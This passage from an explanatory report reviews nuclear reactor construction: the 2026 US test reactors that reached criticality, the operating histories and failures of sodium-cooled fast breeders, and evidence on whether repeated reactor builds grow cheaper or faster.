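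In Canada, Ontario Power Generation is building the first BWRX-300 at Darlington. This 300-megawatt design from GE Vernova Hitachi boils water in the reactor vessel and has no separate steam generators. Ontario approved construction in May 2025, with a budget of C$6.1 billion for the first unit and C$1.6 billion for facilities it will share with three more units. The first unit should start operating by the end of 2030. It is much too early to measure an overrun, though the budget already allows for a first unit that costs more than the others.

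### The American test reactors of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order with the goal of bringing three new test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026. That August the US Department of Energy chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). The companies pay their own costs and build under the department's authorisation, without the NRC licence that a commercial plant needs.

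Four reactors met the date:

| Reactor | Company | First critical | Place | Operation by early July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Emery County, Utah | Zero power, then tens of kilowatts of heat |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |

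The Department of Energy (2026) counts all four reactors and says they exceeded the goal. Unity belonged to a successor programme, so Aalo's reactor was the pilot programme's third. It went critical at 12:20 a.m. on the last day, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Freedom Bunker also describes the target as three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Ward 250 fits that description.

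The goal was easier to meet than a deadline for a single project because any three of the 11 projects would count. If each had a 40% chance of being ready on time, and their delays were independent, there would be an 88% chance of at least three succeeding. Three met the deadline, and the rest were late or still at an early stage. Radiant, which is developing a one-megawatt gas-cooled reactor, expected in June to miss the date and was still in its final safety review in November. Oklo's Groves-1 went critical in August, and Oklo (2026) announced in November that the department had cleared it for unrestricted operation.

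A reactor is critical when k, the ratio of fissions in one generation of neutrons to fissions in the generation before, is exactly 1. The chain reaction then continues at a steady rate, whereas it dies away if k is below 1. The steady rate can be very low, so a reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat. At Aalo, operators added fuel in stages and compared the neutron count with their model's predictions until k reached 1.

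Such a test checks the model of the core, the control rods and the instruments. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) explains that Mark-0 did not need flowing coolant for the test. Aalo tested its fuel without the sodium that will cool its power reactor, and is building a separate rig without nuclear fuel to test the sodium. Only Ward 250 had gone further by the deadline. It is cooled by helium and has an initial test power of 100 kilowatts of heat, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). An AP1000 produces about 34,000 times as much heat. *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026) reports that Ward 250 powered a computer chip on 1 July.

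A power plant has to remove heat continuously, turn it into electricity and keep working for decades while radiation, corrosion and vibration wear out its parts. It also has to refuel, keep a trained staff and sell power at a price that covers its cost. A zero-power test would not have found any of the faults described above at the EPR and AP1000 plants, because none of them was a failure to start a chain reaction.

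Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said that "our country simply forgot how to build", and that physics had never been the hardest problem. His company went from breaking ground to criticality in eight months, which suggests that organisation and approvals cause much of the usual delay in building a test reactor. But these reactors are tiny, and the department had changed the rules for them. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), it rewrote its safety and security standards after consulting the companies but not the public, and exempted the projects from environmental reviews. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said the changes discarded decades of safety lessons. The department says the rules it cut were unnecessary. A few months of operation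 at low power cannot settle that dispute, because the rules exist mainly to prevent rare accidents.

Breakthrough Journal defends the programme on other grounds, arguing that nuclear developers have often gone straight from paper designs to a full commercial plant, where every unresolved problem appears when it is most expensive to fix. A large reactor costs too much to build only as a prototype, so the first customer's plant becomes the test. With small reactors, a company can build one, learn from it and change the design before selling any. This resembles RAND's advice to run a first plant before designing the next, and it applies to the causes that only operation can reveal.

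The benefit depends on how long and how hard the companies run their prototypes. Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 to make room for its successor, Mark-1, according to Freedom Bunker. In 2027 the company hopes to keep Mark-1 generating electricity at full power for half a year. Radiant plans to run its prototype for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Runs of that length could expose a weak pump or a leaking joint, but the damage to Taishan's fuel appeared only after about two years.

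## Case histories of sodium-cooled fast breeder reactors

Sodium-cooled fast breeder reactors use liquid sodium as coolant and can make more fuel than they consume. Several countries built prototypes and ran some for decades. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson et al., 2010) traces their history in six countries, which had built nearly 20 of these reactors by then. Its publisher, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, is a group of arms-control experts who want to reduce stocks of plutonium. Most of the volume is critical of breeders, but Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia, does not share this pessimism.

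### Why designers chose sodium

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits easily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is poor fuel but turns into plutonium-239, a good fuel, within days of absorbing a neutron. A breeder has a "blanket" of uranium-238 around its core to absorb escaping neutrons.

A reactor needs spare neutrons to breed fuel. When a plutonium-239 nucleus absorbs a fast neutron, it releases about 2.4 new ones on average. One has to keep the chain reaction going and another has to make a replacement plutonium nucleus, which leaves 0.4 to cover losses and make extra fuel. With slow neutrons the average is about 2.1, so only 0.1 is left, and the coolant and steel usually absorb more than that.

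Water is a bad coolant for a fast breeder because its hydrogen slows neutrons down. When a neutron hits a nucleus A times as heavy as itself, it loses on average 2A/(1 + A)² of its energy. That is 50% for hydrogen (A = 1) and 8% for sodium (A = 23). After ten collisions, a neutron has on average 0.1% of its original energy left if it hit hydrogen nuclei and 43% if it hit sodium nuclei.

Fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split a nucleus, so the fuel has to contain more than 20% fissile material, compared with 4–5% in most water-cooled reactors. The core is small and produces heat at a very high rate. The Soviet BR-5 test reactor released up to 500 kilowatts per litre of core, about five times as much as a typical pressurised-water reactor.

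Sodium conducts heat away from the core very well. It is liquid from 98°C to 883°C, so it doesn't need high pressure to keep it from boiling, whereas a pressurised-water reactor runs at more than 150 atmospheres. If a sodium pipe breaks, the coolant does not flash into vapour, and it usually still covers the core. Other liquid metals had worse drawbacks. Mercury corroded the steel in an early Soviet reactor, and lead and bismuth also attack steel.

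### What makes sodium difficult

Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water:

2Na + 2H₂O → 2NaOH + H₂

Sodium reacts with water to produce heat, caustic sodium hydroxide and hydrogen, which can explode. But a power station needs steam, so the reactor's heat has to pass from sodium to water through the walls of thin steel tubes.

Some of the sodium in the core also turns into radioactive sodium-24, which has a half-life of 15 hours. To keep this sodium away from water, designers add a second loop of clean sodium between the reactor and the steam generators. The extra pumps, pipes and heat exchangers are expensive. Pshakin reports that the BN-600, a 600-megawatt Soviet breeder, contains about 50% more structural material than a 1,000-megawatt Russian water-cooled reactor.

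Sodium-cooled reactors are slow to repair. When a water-cooled reactor is shut down, workers can open the vessel, flood the space above it and watch their tools through the water. Sodium is opaque, and it freezes unless heaters keep the pipes warm. Workers also have to keep air out, so they fill the space above the sodium with a gas such as argon. Before a major repair they may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and clean off the residue, which can take months or years.

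Even a small leak can take a long time to clean up. In September 2002, a badly made valve in India's Fast Breeder Test Reactor (FBTR) leaked 75 kilograms of radioactive sodium. Workers waited ten days before approaching it, long enough for the sodium-24 to fall by a factor of about 65,000 (16 half-lives), but radiation near the spill was still dangerous. The room normally contained nitrogen, and when the operators replaced it with air so that people could breathe, the sodium caught fire. They put the nitrogen back and sent workers in with masks and air hoses. The cleanup took about three months.

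Sodium can be dangerous even after a reactor has closed. In 1994, at Cadarache in France, engineers used alcohol to clean about 100 kilograms of sodium out of a tank from the Rapsodie test reactor. The tank burst and the gases exploded, killing one engineer and injuring four other people.

### Melted fuel at EBR-I and Fermi 1

In December 1951 Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), in Idaho, became the first nuclear plant to generate electricity, enough for four light bulbs. It had a dangerous flaw in that a rise in power sped up the chain reaction, which raised the power further. Operators were studying this effect on 29 November 1955 when 40–50% of the core melted. The fuel rods had bent towards the centre as they heated, which brought the fuel closer together. Engineers removed the damaged core and about two years later started a new core that had firmly braced rods and did not have the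 problem.

Fermi 1, a 66-megawatt power station near Detroit, went critical in 1963. In October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium into part of the core, and two of the 105 fuel assemblies melted. Builders had added the plate late in the project to help contain molten fuel in an accident.

Repairs took about four years, and a sodium explosion in May 1970 delayed the restart until July. In 1971 the plant produced only 3.4% of the electricity it could have generated at full power. Its owners declined to buy more fuel, and it closed in 1972. Designers of later reactors gave each fuel assembly several inlets so that one loose object could not cut off its coolant.

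### Leaks between sodium and water

The water in a steam generator is at much higher pressure than the sodium on the other side of the tubes. If a tube cracks, a jet of water or steam shoots into the sodium, and the hot, caustic products of the reaction can cut through neighboring tubes.

Steam generators leaked in the US Navy's sodium-cooled prototype on land, which ran from 1955 to 1957, and again in the submarine *Seawolf*. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's reactor programme, replaced the submarine's reactor with a water-cooled one.

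The Soviet BN-350, on the Caspian Sea, began operating in 1972. A steam generator failed in late 1973 and caused a large sodium fire. Pshakin says the designers had not done enough experiments on the steam generators and that quality control of the welding was inadequate. Repairs took about four months, and the reactor then ran until 1999.

Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor (PFR), at Dounreay in Scotland, lost much more time to smaller leaks. The leaks appeared in 1974, and in spring 1975 only one of the three cooling circuits was in use and the reactor had not yet exceeded 12% of its planned heat output. All three circuits were running by August 1976, but the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which owned the plant, was already planning to replace the heat exchangers with a design less prone to corrosion. In its first ten years the PFR generated 9.9% of its potential output.

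In February 1987 a steam generator tube in the Prototype Fast Reactor (PFR) that had worn thin from vibration burst. The reaction between the escaping steam and the sodium broke 39 more tubes within about ten seconds, and the reactor was out of service for about six months.

France's 250-megawatt Phénix had at least four leaks of water into sodium between April 1982 and March 1983. In one, about 30 litres of water entered the sodium, enough to make roughly 19 cubic metres of hydrogen at atmospheric pressure. The flame from the reaction burned holes in two tubes and the outer shell. Because of the four leaks, the plant lost six months of output and ran at two-thirds power for another nine months.

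### The storage drum and gas leaks at Superphénix

Superphénix, a 1,240-megawatt reactor in eastern France, joined the grid in January 1986. Operators moved fuel in and out through a large drum of sodium beside the reactor. In April 1987 they found that the drum was leaking because its designers had chosen the wrong steel.

The drum's outer wall contained the leak, although the original design had only one wall. Engineers could not repair the drum, so they spent ten months developing a new way to load and unload fuel. Testing and approval took another 13 months. Staff cuts made the work harder. The engineering company Novatome had laid off 430 of its 750 employees in late 1985, and when the drum leaked, nobody on hand knew how to open the electronic database for it.

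The reactor restarted in April 1989. In July 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the system and oxidised the sodium, which took eight months to purify. That December the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under heavy snow. In late 1994, soon after another restart, an argon leak from a heat exchanger shut down the reactor until September 1995.

Court rulings and political reviews also kept Superphénix closed. The owners asked to restart the reactor in summer 1991, but a French court had just cancelled its licence, and it did not get a new one until July 1994. The reactor ran for the last time in December 1996. A new government that included the Green Party then decided to close it permanently.

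### Unexplained power drops at Phénix

Phénix had the best early record of the western European breeders. It went less than 10% over budget and reached full power in March 1974, 18 days early. By 1988 it had averaged 60.5% of its potential output.

On three days in August and September 1989, and again in September 1990, the power of the Phénix reactor suddenly fell by 28–45% within 50 milliseconds and then rose briefly above the starting level. Engineers feared that a larger rise could get out of control. They suspected that an argon bubble in the core was the cause but never confirmed it.

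The investigation took 200 person-years and produced about 500 documents. French researchers later favoured the idea that the fuel assemblies had briefly moved outwards, which would slow the chain reaction, but they did not establish what had moved them. Similar events were on record from 1976 and 1978, and engineers at the time had wrongly blamed them on slipping control rods.

The reactor was shut down for most of 1991–94 and then had a long refurbishment. In 2003 the regulator let it run at less than two-thirds of its original power, and it closed in 2009.

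### The broken temperature probe at Monju

Monju, Japan's 280-megawatt prototype, started supplying electricity in August 1995. On 8 December a thermowell broke. A thermowell is a closed metal tube that sticks into a pipe and protects a temperature sensor from the coolant. About 640 kilograms of sodium escaped from the non-radioactive secondary loop and burned. Nobody was hurt and no significant radioactivity escaped.

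The flowing sodium had shaken the tube until it cracked from metal fatigue. When liquid flows past a thin tube, swirls called vortices break away from alternate sides and push the tube from side to side at a frequency of about 0.2 × v/d, where v is the flow speed and d is the tube's diameter. The sideways shaking is strongest when this frequency matches the tube's natural frequency, n, which happens at a flow speed of about 5 × n × d. Designers can avoid this by making the tube stiff enough.

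Vortices can also break away from both sides at once and shake the tube back and forth along the flow. This can begin at about a quarter of the flow speed that causes sideways shaking. Monju's designers had checked for sideways shaking but not for this back-and-forth motion. Engineers already knew about it from other structures, including steel piles at a British oil terminal in the 1960s, but the design rules for thermowells did not yet cover it. The operator later fitted shorter, tapered tubes.

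Replacing these tubes was a small job, but Monju did not restart for more than 14 years. The operator had hidden some of its video of the damage, which destroyed public trust, and safety reviews and lawsuits followed.

### Handling accidents under sodium

Monju restarted in May 2010 for low-power tests. That August, a refuelling machine weighing about three tonnes slipped and fell into the reactor vessel as workers were removing it. The machine bent and jammed, and workers could not get it out until June 2011. In 2012 inspectors learned that the operator had missed checks on thousands of parts, and the government abandoned Monju in 2016.

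India's FBTR had a serious fuel-handling accident in May 1987. After a protective circuit failed, staff bypassed it and rotated the machinery above the core while part of a fuel assembly was sticking out. The rotation bent the assembly and the tops of 28 others, and attempts to fix the problem bent a strong guide tube by 32 centimetres. Engineers had to build a remote cutter, remove the tube in pieces without dropping metal chips into the core, and inspect the damage with a periscope. The reactor was shut down for two years.

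In 2007 a test device jammed in Joyo, Japan's smaller experimental breeder, and damaged equipment above the core. Workers did not finish removing the damaged parts until 2014.

### Reactors that ran well

Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a 20-megawatt plant in Idaho, operated for 30 years. Its operators raised its power slowly and reached the design level in September 1969, almost six years after the first chain reaction with sodium in the reactor. Its steam generators had double-walled tubes to keep sodium and water apart if one wall cracked, and the two never leaked into each other. EBR-II had a sodium fire during maintenance in 1968. Sackett, a former manager at the laboratory that ran it, argues that EBR-II showed sodium-cooled power plants were viable.

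The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), in Washington State, ran reliably while testing fuel from 1982 to 1992. It released its heat into the air, so it didn't need steam generators, the part that caused the most trouble in other reactors. In 1967 its planners expected it to cost $87.5 million and reach full power in early 1974, but it cost several times as much and entered service about eight years late.

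The BN-600, a large plant that makes steam, joined the Soviet grid in 1980. By 1997 it had had 27 sodium leaks, 14 of which caused fires. The largest leak was 1,000 litres. The designers had learned from the BN-350 to put the steam generators in separate bunkers and include a spare, so operators could isolate and repair a damaged unit while the reactor kept running.

Cochran and colleagues attribute the BN-600's good record to its operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires. The plant also has no containment building, the strong outer structure that holds in radioactivity after an accident. A Western regulator might not have allowed it to operate this way. The plant's spare equipment and separate bunkers also helped by shortening the shutdowns caused by leaks.

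### Load factors and costs

A plant's load factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it could generate running at full power all the time. The load factors below, except Monju's, come from International Atomic Energy Agency data that Cochran and colleagues reproduce. The BN-600's figure covers the years up to about 2009.

| Reactor | Capacity | Years on the grid | Load factor | Construction cost against plan |
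|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-600, Russia | 600 MW | 1980– | 71.5% | No figure |
| Phénix, France | 250 MW | 1973–2009 | 33.7% | Less than 10% over |
| PFR, UK | 250 MW | 1975–94 | 20.6% | No figure |
| Superphénix, France | 1,240 MW | 1986–96 | 6.6% | 80% over |
| Monju, Japan | 280 MW | 1995 | Near zero | 48% over |

Water-cooled reactors averaged about 80% at the time. The PFR must have improved to around 30% in its second decade, since its average for the first was only 9.9%. Another published figure for Phénix is 44.6%, but it leaves out 1997–2004, when the reactor hardly ran.

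Phénix shows that a first large prototype can meet its budget and still have serious trouble after 15 years. Superphénix turned out much worse than its cost overrun alone suggests. One of its directors put its total cost, including operation and dismantling, at 65 billion francs. It generated 8.2 terawatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour cost almost eight francs, about 30 times the 0.25-franc price French auditors assumed for its electricity.

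### Sodium, small parts, politics and cheap uranium

Sodium alone cannot explain these results, because the BN-600's load factor was nearly 11 times that of Superphénix with the same coolant. But sodium makes ordinary faults more costly. Rickover complained in 1956 that sodium-cooled reactors were "susceptible to prolonged shutdown as a result of even minor malfunctions" (quoted by Cochran and colleagues), and the record of the next 50 years largely supports him.

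Most of the long shutdowns started with a fairly small or secondary part, such as a weld, a temperature probe or a storage drum. Designers' predictions about the core were often very accurate. They calculated that the BN-350 would need 198 fuel assemblies to go critical, and it needed 200. The main exceptions are EBR-I and the power drops at Phénix.

AEA staff used a similar argument to defend the PFR, saying that the reactor worked well and only the steam generators and turbine gave trouble. Walt Patterson, who wrote the British chapter, calls this special pleading. In his view, a sodium-cooled power station that cannot reliably boil water has a basic design problem. His reply is fair, because the need to keep sodium and water apart follows from the choice of coolant. It is a weaker argument against sodium-cooled plants in general, since EBR-II and the BN-600 coped with the same difficulty.

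Politics clearly shortened the life of Superphénix, but the plant would have had a poor record anyway. A dispute over its licence took up about three of its 11 years, but excluding those years raises its load factor only from 6.6% to about 9%. The plant produced almost half of its electricity in its last year, when it ran at a little over a third of capacity, so it may have been improving when the government closed it. At Monju, politics and mistrust explain far more of the lost time, since the physical damage was small.

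Countries did not build many more breeders because uranium was cheap. Its price rose from $6 to $40 a pound between 1973 and 1976, and in 1976 the head of the French atomic energy commission predicted 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000. But mining companies found more uranium and countries built fewer reactors than planned, so the price fell to about $15 by the mid-1980s.

Even at $130 a kilogram, uranium adds only about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from a water-cooled reactor. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a 25% higher construction cost for a breeder would add about 1.3 cents. A breeder that needed no fresh uranium would therefore still be more expensive. Low uranium prices gave governments less reason to pay for repairs and try again after the leaks and the broken thermowell.

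### Faults that came back

Some of the faults appeared again after engineers had seen them in an earlier reactor.

| Fault | Earlier case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaking into sodium | US Navy prototype, 1955–57 | BN-350, 1973; PFR, 1974 and 1987; Phénix, 1982–83 |
| Flow shaking a part until it fails | PFR, 1987 | Monju, 1995 |
| Damage while moving equipment under sodium | FBTR, 1987 | Joyo, 2007; Monju, 2010 |
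| Sudden power changes in the core | Phénix, 1976 and 1978 | Phénix, 1989–90 |

In each later case, designers knew the general danger, but the details were often new. A designer who knew that sodium could make a steam-generator tube vibrate did not necessarily know that a temperature probe would vibrate in a different direction. The chemical companies in RAND's study had the same problem.

Countries also planned new reactors before they had learned much from the previous ones. France decided to build Superphénix in April 1976, three months before the first substantial sodium fire at Phénix. In Britain, the AEA planned in 1971 to begin its first commercial breeder in 1974, after the PFR had run for a year or two, but the PFR did not go critical until March 1974.

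Engineers did eliminate some faults. Braced fuel rods solved EBR-I's problem, and no large fast reactor has repeated Fermi 1's blockage and partial meltdown.

### Breeders in 2026

Russia began building the BN-800 in the 1980s, stopped after the Chernobyl accident and resumed in 2006. The reactor began supplying the grid in December 2015 and has run on a full core of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel since 2022. Before it was finished, Russian engineers expected it to cost about 40% more per kilowatt than a water-cooled reactor.

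China began building the first of two 600-megawatt CFR-600 reactors in December 2017 and planned to connect it to the grid in 2023. Outside analysts reported low-power operation that year, but China has published very little about how well the reactor runs.

Construction of India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) began in October 2004 and was due to finish in 2010. The reactor went critical on 6 April 2026, according to Down To Earth's *One step closer*, after more than 21 years instead of about six. The government raised the original budget of 34.9 billion rupees by 63%, to 56.8 billion, and further increases followed.

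M. V. Ramana, a physicist who wrote the chapter on India for Cochran and colleagues, warned in 2010 that the PFBR's budget was too low. Officials expected the reactor to cost $1,292 per kilowatt, less than India's newest heavy-water reactors at $1,371, although breeders elsewhere had cost much more than water-cooled plants. Ramana based the warning on the record of earlier reactors and did not need to predict which part would cause trouble. He has since told Down To Earth that the delay shows that these reactors "are quite complicated".

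Khaleej Times' *India hits nuclear breakthrough with successful test of prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026) notes that India will be only the second country, after Russia, with a commercial fast breeder once the PFBR is fully operational. Reaching full operation could take some time. India's FBTR went critical in 1985, but its steam generator did not start working until 1993.

TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded, is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like EBR-II, it uses metal fuel and has its main sodium equipment in one large pool. It is a fast reactor, but it is meant to generate electricity, not breed fuel. The U.S. government will pay up to $2 billion of the cost, according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction*.

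Natrium's design avoids the fault that recurred most often. The reactor heats a store of molten salt, and the salt makes the steam, so sodium and water are never on opposite sides of the same tube. But sodium can also react with this type of salt, and engineers have much less experience with leaks between sodium and salt.

TerraPower first aimed to open the plant in 2028, but it had expected to buy fuel from Russia and lost that supply after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised construction on 4 March 2026, and TerraPower (2026) announced the official start on 23 April, calling the plant a "commercial blueprint" for a fleet. Its main contractor, Bechtel, said then it was developing a construction method it could repeat at later plants.

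Five months later Bechtel left the project. TerraPower intends to invite new bids for the contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The company says work will continue and the plant will still open in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

That date leaves little time for delays. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* gives the end of February 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. TerraPower would then have ten months to get a separate operating licence, load the fuel and start the reactor. The BN-600 took six weeks to go from its first chain reaction to supplying the grid, but the PFR took ten months, and leaks then kept most of its cooling circuits out of use.

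## What changes when the same design is built again

TerraPower wants its Wyoming plant to be the model for a fleet, and many companies accept an expensive first plant because they expect the copies to cost less. The copies are also a natural experiment on what went wrong the first time. If the first plant's problems came from a lack of knowledge, later plants should go better, as long as the workforce, suppliers, safety rules and site conditions stay much the same.

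### The learning rate

The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C and the learning rate is r, unit n costs C × n^b, where b is the base-2 logarithm of 1 − r.

At a learning rate of 20%, the exponent b is about −0.32, and each doubling of the number of units built cuts the unit cost by 20%. Unit two costs 80% as much as the first, unit four 64% and unit eight 51%. The first eight units together cost about 5.3 times as much as the first alone, an average of 67% each. The next 20% reduction comes only with unit 16, so most of the saving comes early.

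In *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, a survey of earlier research written for RAND, Hess (1985) found cost improvement rates from 5% to 40%, usually between 20% and 30%. The table shows what such rates would mean if they apply, as is usual, to each doubling of the number of units built.

| Learning rate | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
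| 5% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 22% |

Hess's rates refer to the cost of the product, such as a barrel of fuel, which depends on more than the cost of construction. Raising a plant's output from 50% to 90% of capacity reduces its capital cost per barrel by 44%, even if the next plant costs just as much to build.

Hess also found that companies typically need four or five years to solve the basic performance problems of an innovative process plant, so RAND's advice to run the first plant before designing the next can mean a long wait.

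### Second units at Vogtle, Sanmen and Barakah

Work on Vogtle 4 began only eight months after work on Vogtle 3, and each reactor took a little over ten years. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* cites a US Department of Energy estimate that unit 4 cost 15–20% less than unit 3. Crews also finished important tests 38–76% faster on unit 4, and requests for engineering help fell by about half.

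The dates of the main construction milestones show no consistent improvement from unit 3 to unit 4. The same workers built both reactors, so repairs on unit 3 delayed unit 4. The dates also don't show how many hours of labour each step took. A saving of 15–20% is close to a typical learning rate, but the public data are too limited to confirm that saving.

In China, construction of the first four AP1000s began between April 2009 and June 2010. The first to start, Sanmen 1, took 9.4 years, and the last, Haiyang 2, took 8.6. The shorter time may not reflect learning, because all four entered service within four months of one another. If a shared problem such as the late coolant pumps held up all four, the last to start would have the shortest construction time even if its builders had learned nothing.

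The four Korean-designed reactors at Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, started about a year apart. The table uses dates from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*.

| Unit | First concrete | Operating licence | Commercial operation | Total time | Licence to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2012 | February 2020 | April 2021 | 8.8 years | 14 months |
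| 2 | May 2013 | March 2021 | March 2022 | 8.8 years | 12 months |
| 3 | September 2014 | June 2022 | February 2023 | 8.4 years | 8 months |
| 4 | September 2015 | No date | September 2024 | 9.0 years | – |

The total times barely changed, but the first three units went from licence to commercial operation more quickly each time. The builders finished unit 1 in March 2018, but it then stood idle because the regulator had made more than 400 adverse findings about the operating company's readiness. One underlying problem was that Arabic and Korean speakers had to work together in English, which many of them needed to improve. Better knowledge of the reactor would not have prevented that delay.

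Barakah's builders also started before they had a finished example to copy. The first Korean plant of the same design entered service in December 2016, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENEC, Barakah's owner. By then, work had begun on all four Barakah units.

None of these second units is a good test of learning, because each one started years before the first unit had run.

### The second Chinese series

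China started building its next standard AP1000s, which it calls CAP1000s, in 2022, four years after the first had opened. On the new reactors, builders installed the reactor vessel an average of 547 days after the first concrete, compared with 1,249 days in the first series. They placed the top of the steel containment after an average of 797 days, compared with 1,641. Over five such milestones, the average time fell by 48%.

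This is the strongest evidence of learning in recent reactor construction, but it covers only the early stages. None of the CAP1000s is due to open before 2027. *China Announces Milestones At Two Nuclear Power Plants* (Kraev, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 workers at Lianjiang 1 had just finished the outer containment structure and were starting to install large-scale equipment.

The CAP1400, a larger derivative of the AP1000, provides some evidence about the later stages. The first one, at Shidao Bay, took about 5.4 years to reach the grid, 39% less than the average for the first four AP1000s. The design was new at that size, so its builders must have carried over some of what they learned from the AP1000.

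Between the two series, engineers also revised the modules to avoid earlier problems with fit, and Chinese suppliers now provide more than 80% of the content. The faster schedule therefore reflects several changes.

The cost evidence is weaker still. The first two reactors at Sanmen cost 50 billion yuan. World Nuclear News' *Early construction landmarks for Chinese units* gives a planned investment of about 40 billion yuan for two new reactors at Bailong, 20% less before adjusting for inflation. But this compares Bailong's budget with Sanmen's final cost, and Sanmen's original budget was only 32.4 billion yuan.

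### National cost records

Over longer periods, reactors often became more expensive as countries built more of them. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs per watt rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have changed little since.

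American nuclear construction is a poor test of learning because utilities built many different designs and regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that later American plants cost more than the first ones. Factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers on site, contributed more than half of the rapid cost increase between 1976 and 1987. This suggests that much of the problem was organisational, although late design changes can also create more work for supervisors.

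France is a better test because it built long series of standard reactors. In a Harvard talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu said that French costs stayed level within each design and rose when the country switched to a larger, more complex one. Repetition seems to have prevented increases without lowering costs. But rising wages or stricter safety requirements could have offset some savings from learning.

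Reactor costs in South Korea apparently fell as domestic companies took over more of the work, though Liu cautions that he could not check the Korean data himself. The country has built 27 reactors since the 1970s, typically in under six years each, but its newest three took more than eight, according to the construction magazine ENR.

Liu attributes China's lower costs mainly to domestic suppliers. Plants with more Chinese content cost less per watt, and some Chinese parts, such as tubes and ring cranes, cost half as much as imports. Experience made less difference. Construction firms got faster at structural work as they built more reactors, but installation firms got slower, perhaps because the equipment became more complex and varied between designs. The second reactor in a pair took about as long to build as the first.

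The slower installation is a reason for caution about the CAP1000s, since most of their progress so far has been in structural work. Liu generally assumed that paired reactors cost the same, so his cost data can't be used to tell whether the second was cheaper. Chinese companies also gained experience while they were replacing foreign suppliers, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### Construction times since the 1950s

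The economic historian Rubio-Varas used construction times in *Time is money, but sometimes it costs more* because comparable cost data do not exist for most reactors. She sorted 628 reactors by manufacturer, by the year construction began and by whether the manufacturer was building in its own country. About 84% took less than nine years to build, and only 19, or 3%, took more than 15.

Work on all 19 projects began between 1965 and 1986, and construction times varied much less among later projects. Rubio-Varas therefore disputes Flyvbjerg's claim that the performance of very large projects has not improved in 70 years. She attributes most of the longest delays to outside events. Eight of the 19 projects had Soviet involvement and were affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union, and others were affected by the Latin American debt crisis or the Iranian revolution. American and Soviet manufacturers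 built 13 of the 19 reactors, but those two countries also made the most reactors overall. Only the two reactors at Dungeness B in England were truly first-of-a-kind.

Later events have weakened her argument about recent projects. Her data end in 2020 and leave out the construction times of reactors that were unfinished then. Two of those reactors, Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3, took about 17 years or more to build, and both were early units of a new design.

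About two-thirds of the projects that began after 2000 were in China and Russia, so part of the improvement reflects the shift of construction to those countries. A project with a short construction time can also run far over schedule. Haiyang 2 is counted in the 84%, although it took 8.6 years instead of the planned five or so.

### Solar panels and small reactors

Solar power has had small overruns and falling costs, but Liu argues that the usual explanations for its progress do not apply to nuclear plants. One difference is the number of units. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, so production doubles more than 21 times from the first panel, while a gigawatt of nuclear capacity takes only one large reactor. China's 58 operating reactors would amount to fewer than six doublings even if they all had the same design.

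A solar panel factory can change one step, test the result and correct a mistake within days, while a reactor builder may wait years to repeat a step. Some faults take just as long to appear in either technology, because a manufacturer has to wait to see how a panel ages outdoors. Solar companies also needed customers for all the panels they made, and Liu stresses the German policy that guaranteed revenue to early solar developers.

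The Project Production Institute's *Lean Methods in Nuclear Power* describes Flyvbjerg's proposal to apply the same approach to small reactors. Buyers would order several at a time so that suppliers could improve from one to the next.

Small reactors lose some economies of scale. Under the rule of thumb that RAND used to adjust estimates, cost is proportional to capacity raised to the power 0.6. A reactor a tenth the size would then cost a quarter as much, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. If each doubling of the number built cut the cost by 20%, the builder would need about 17 units to bring the cost per kilowatt down to that of the first large reactor.

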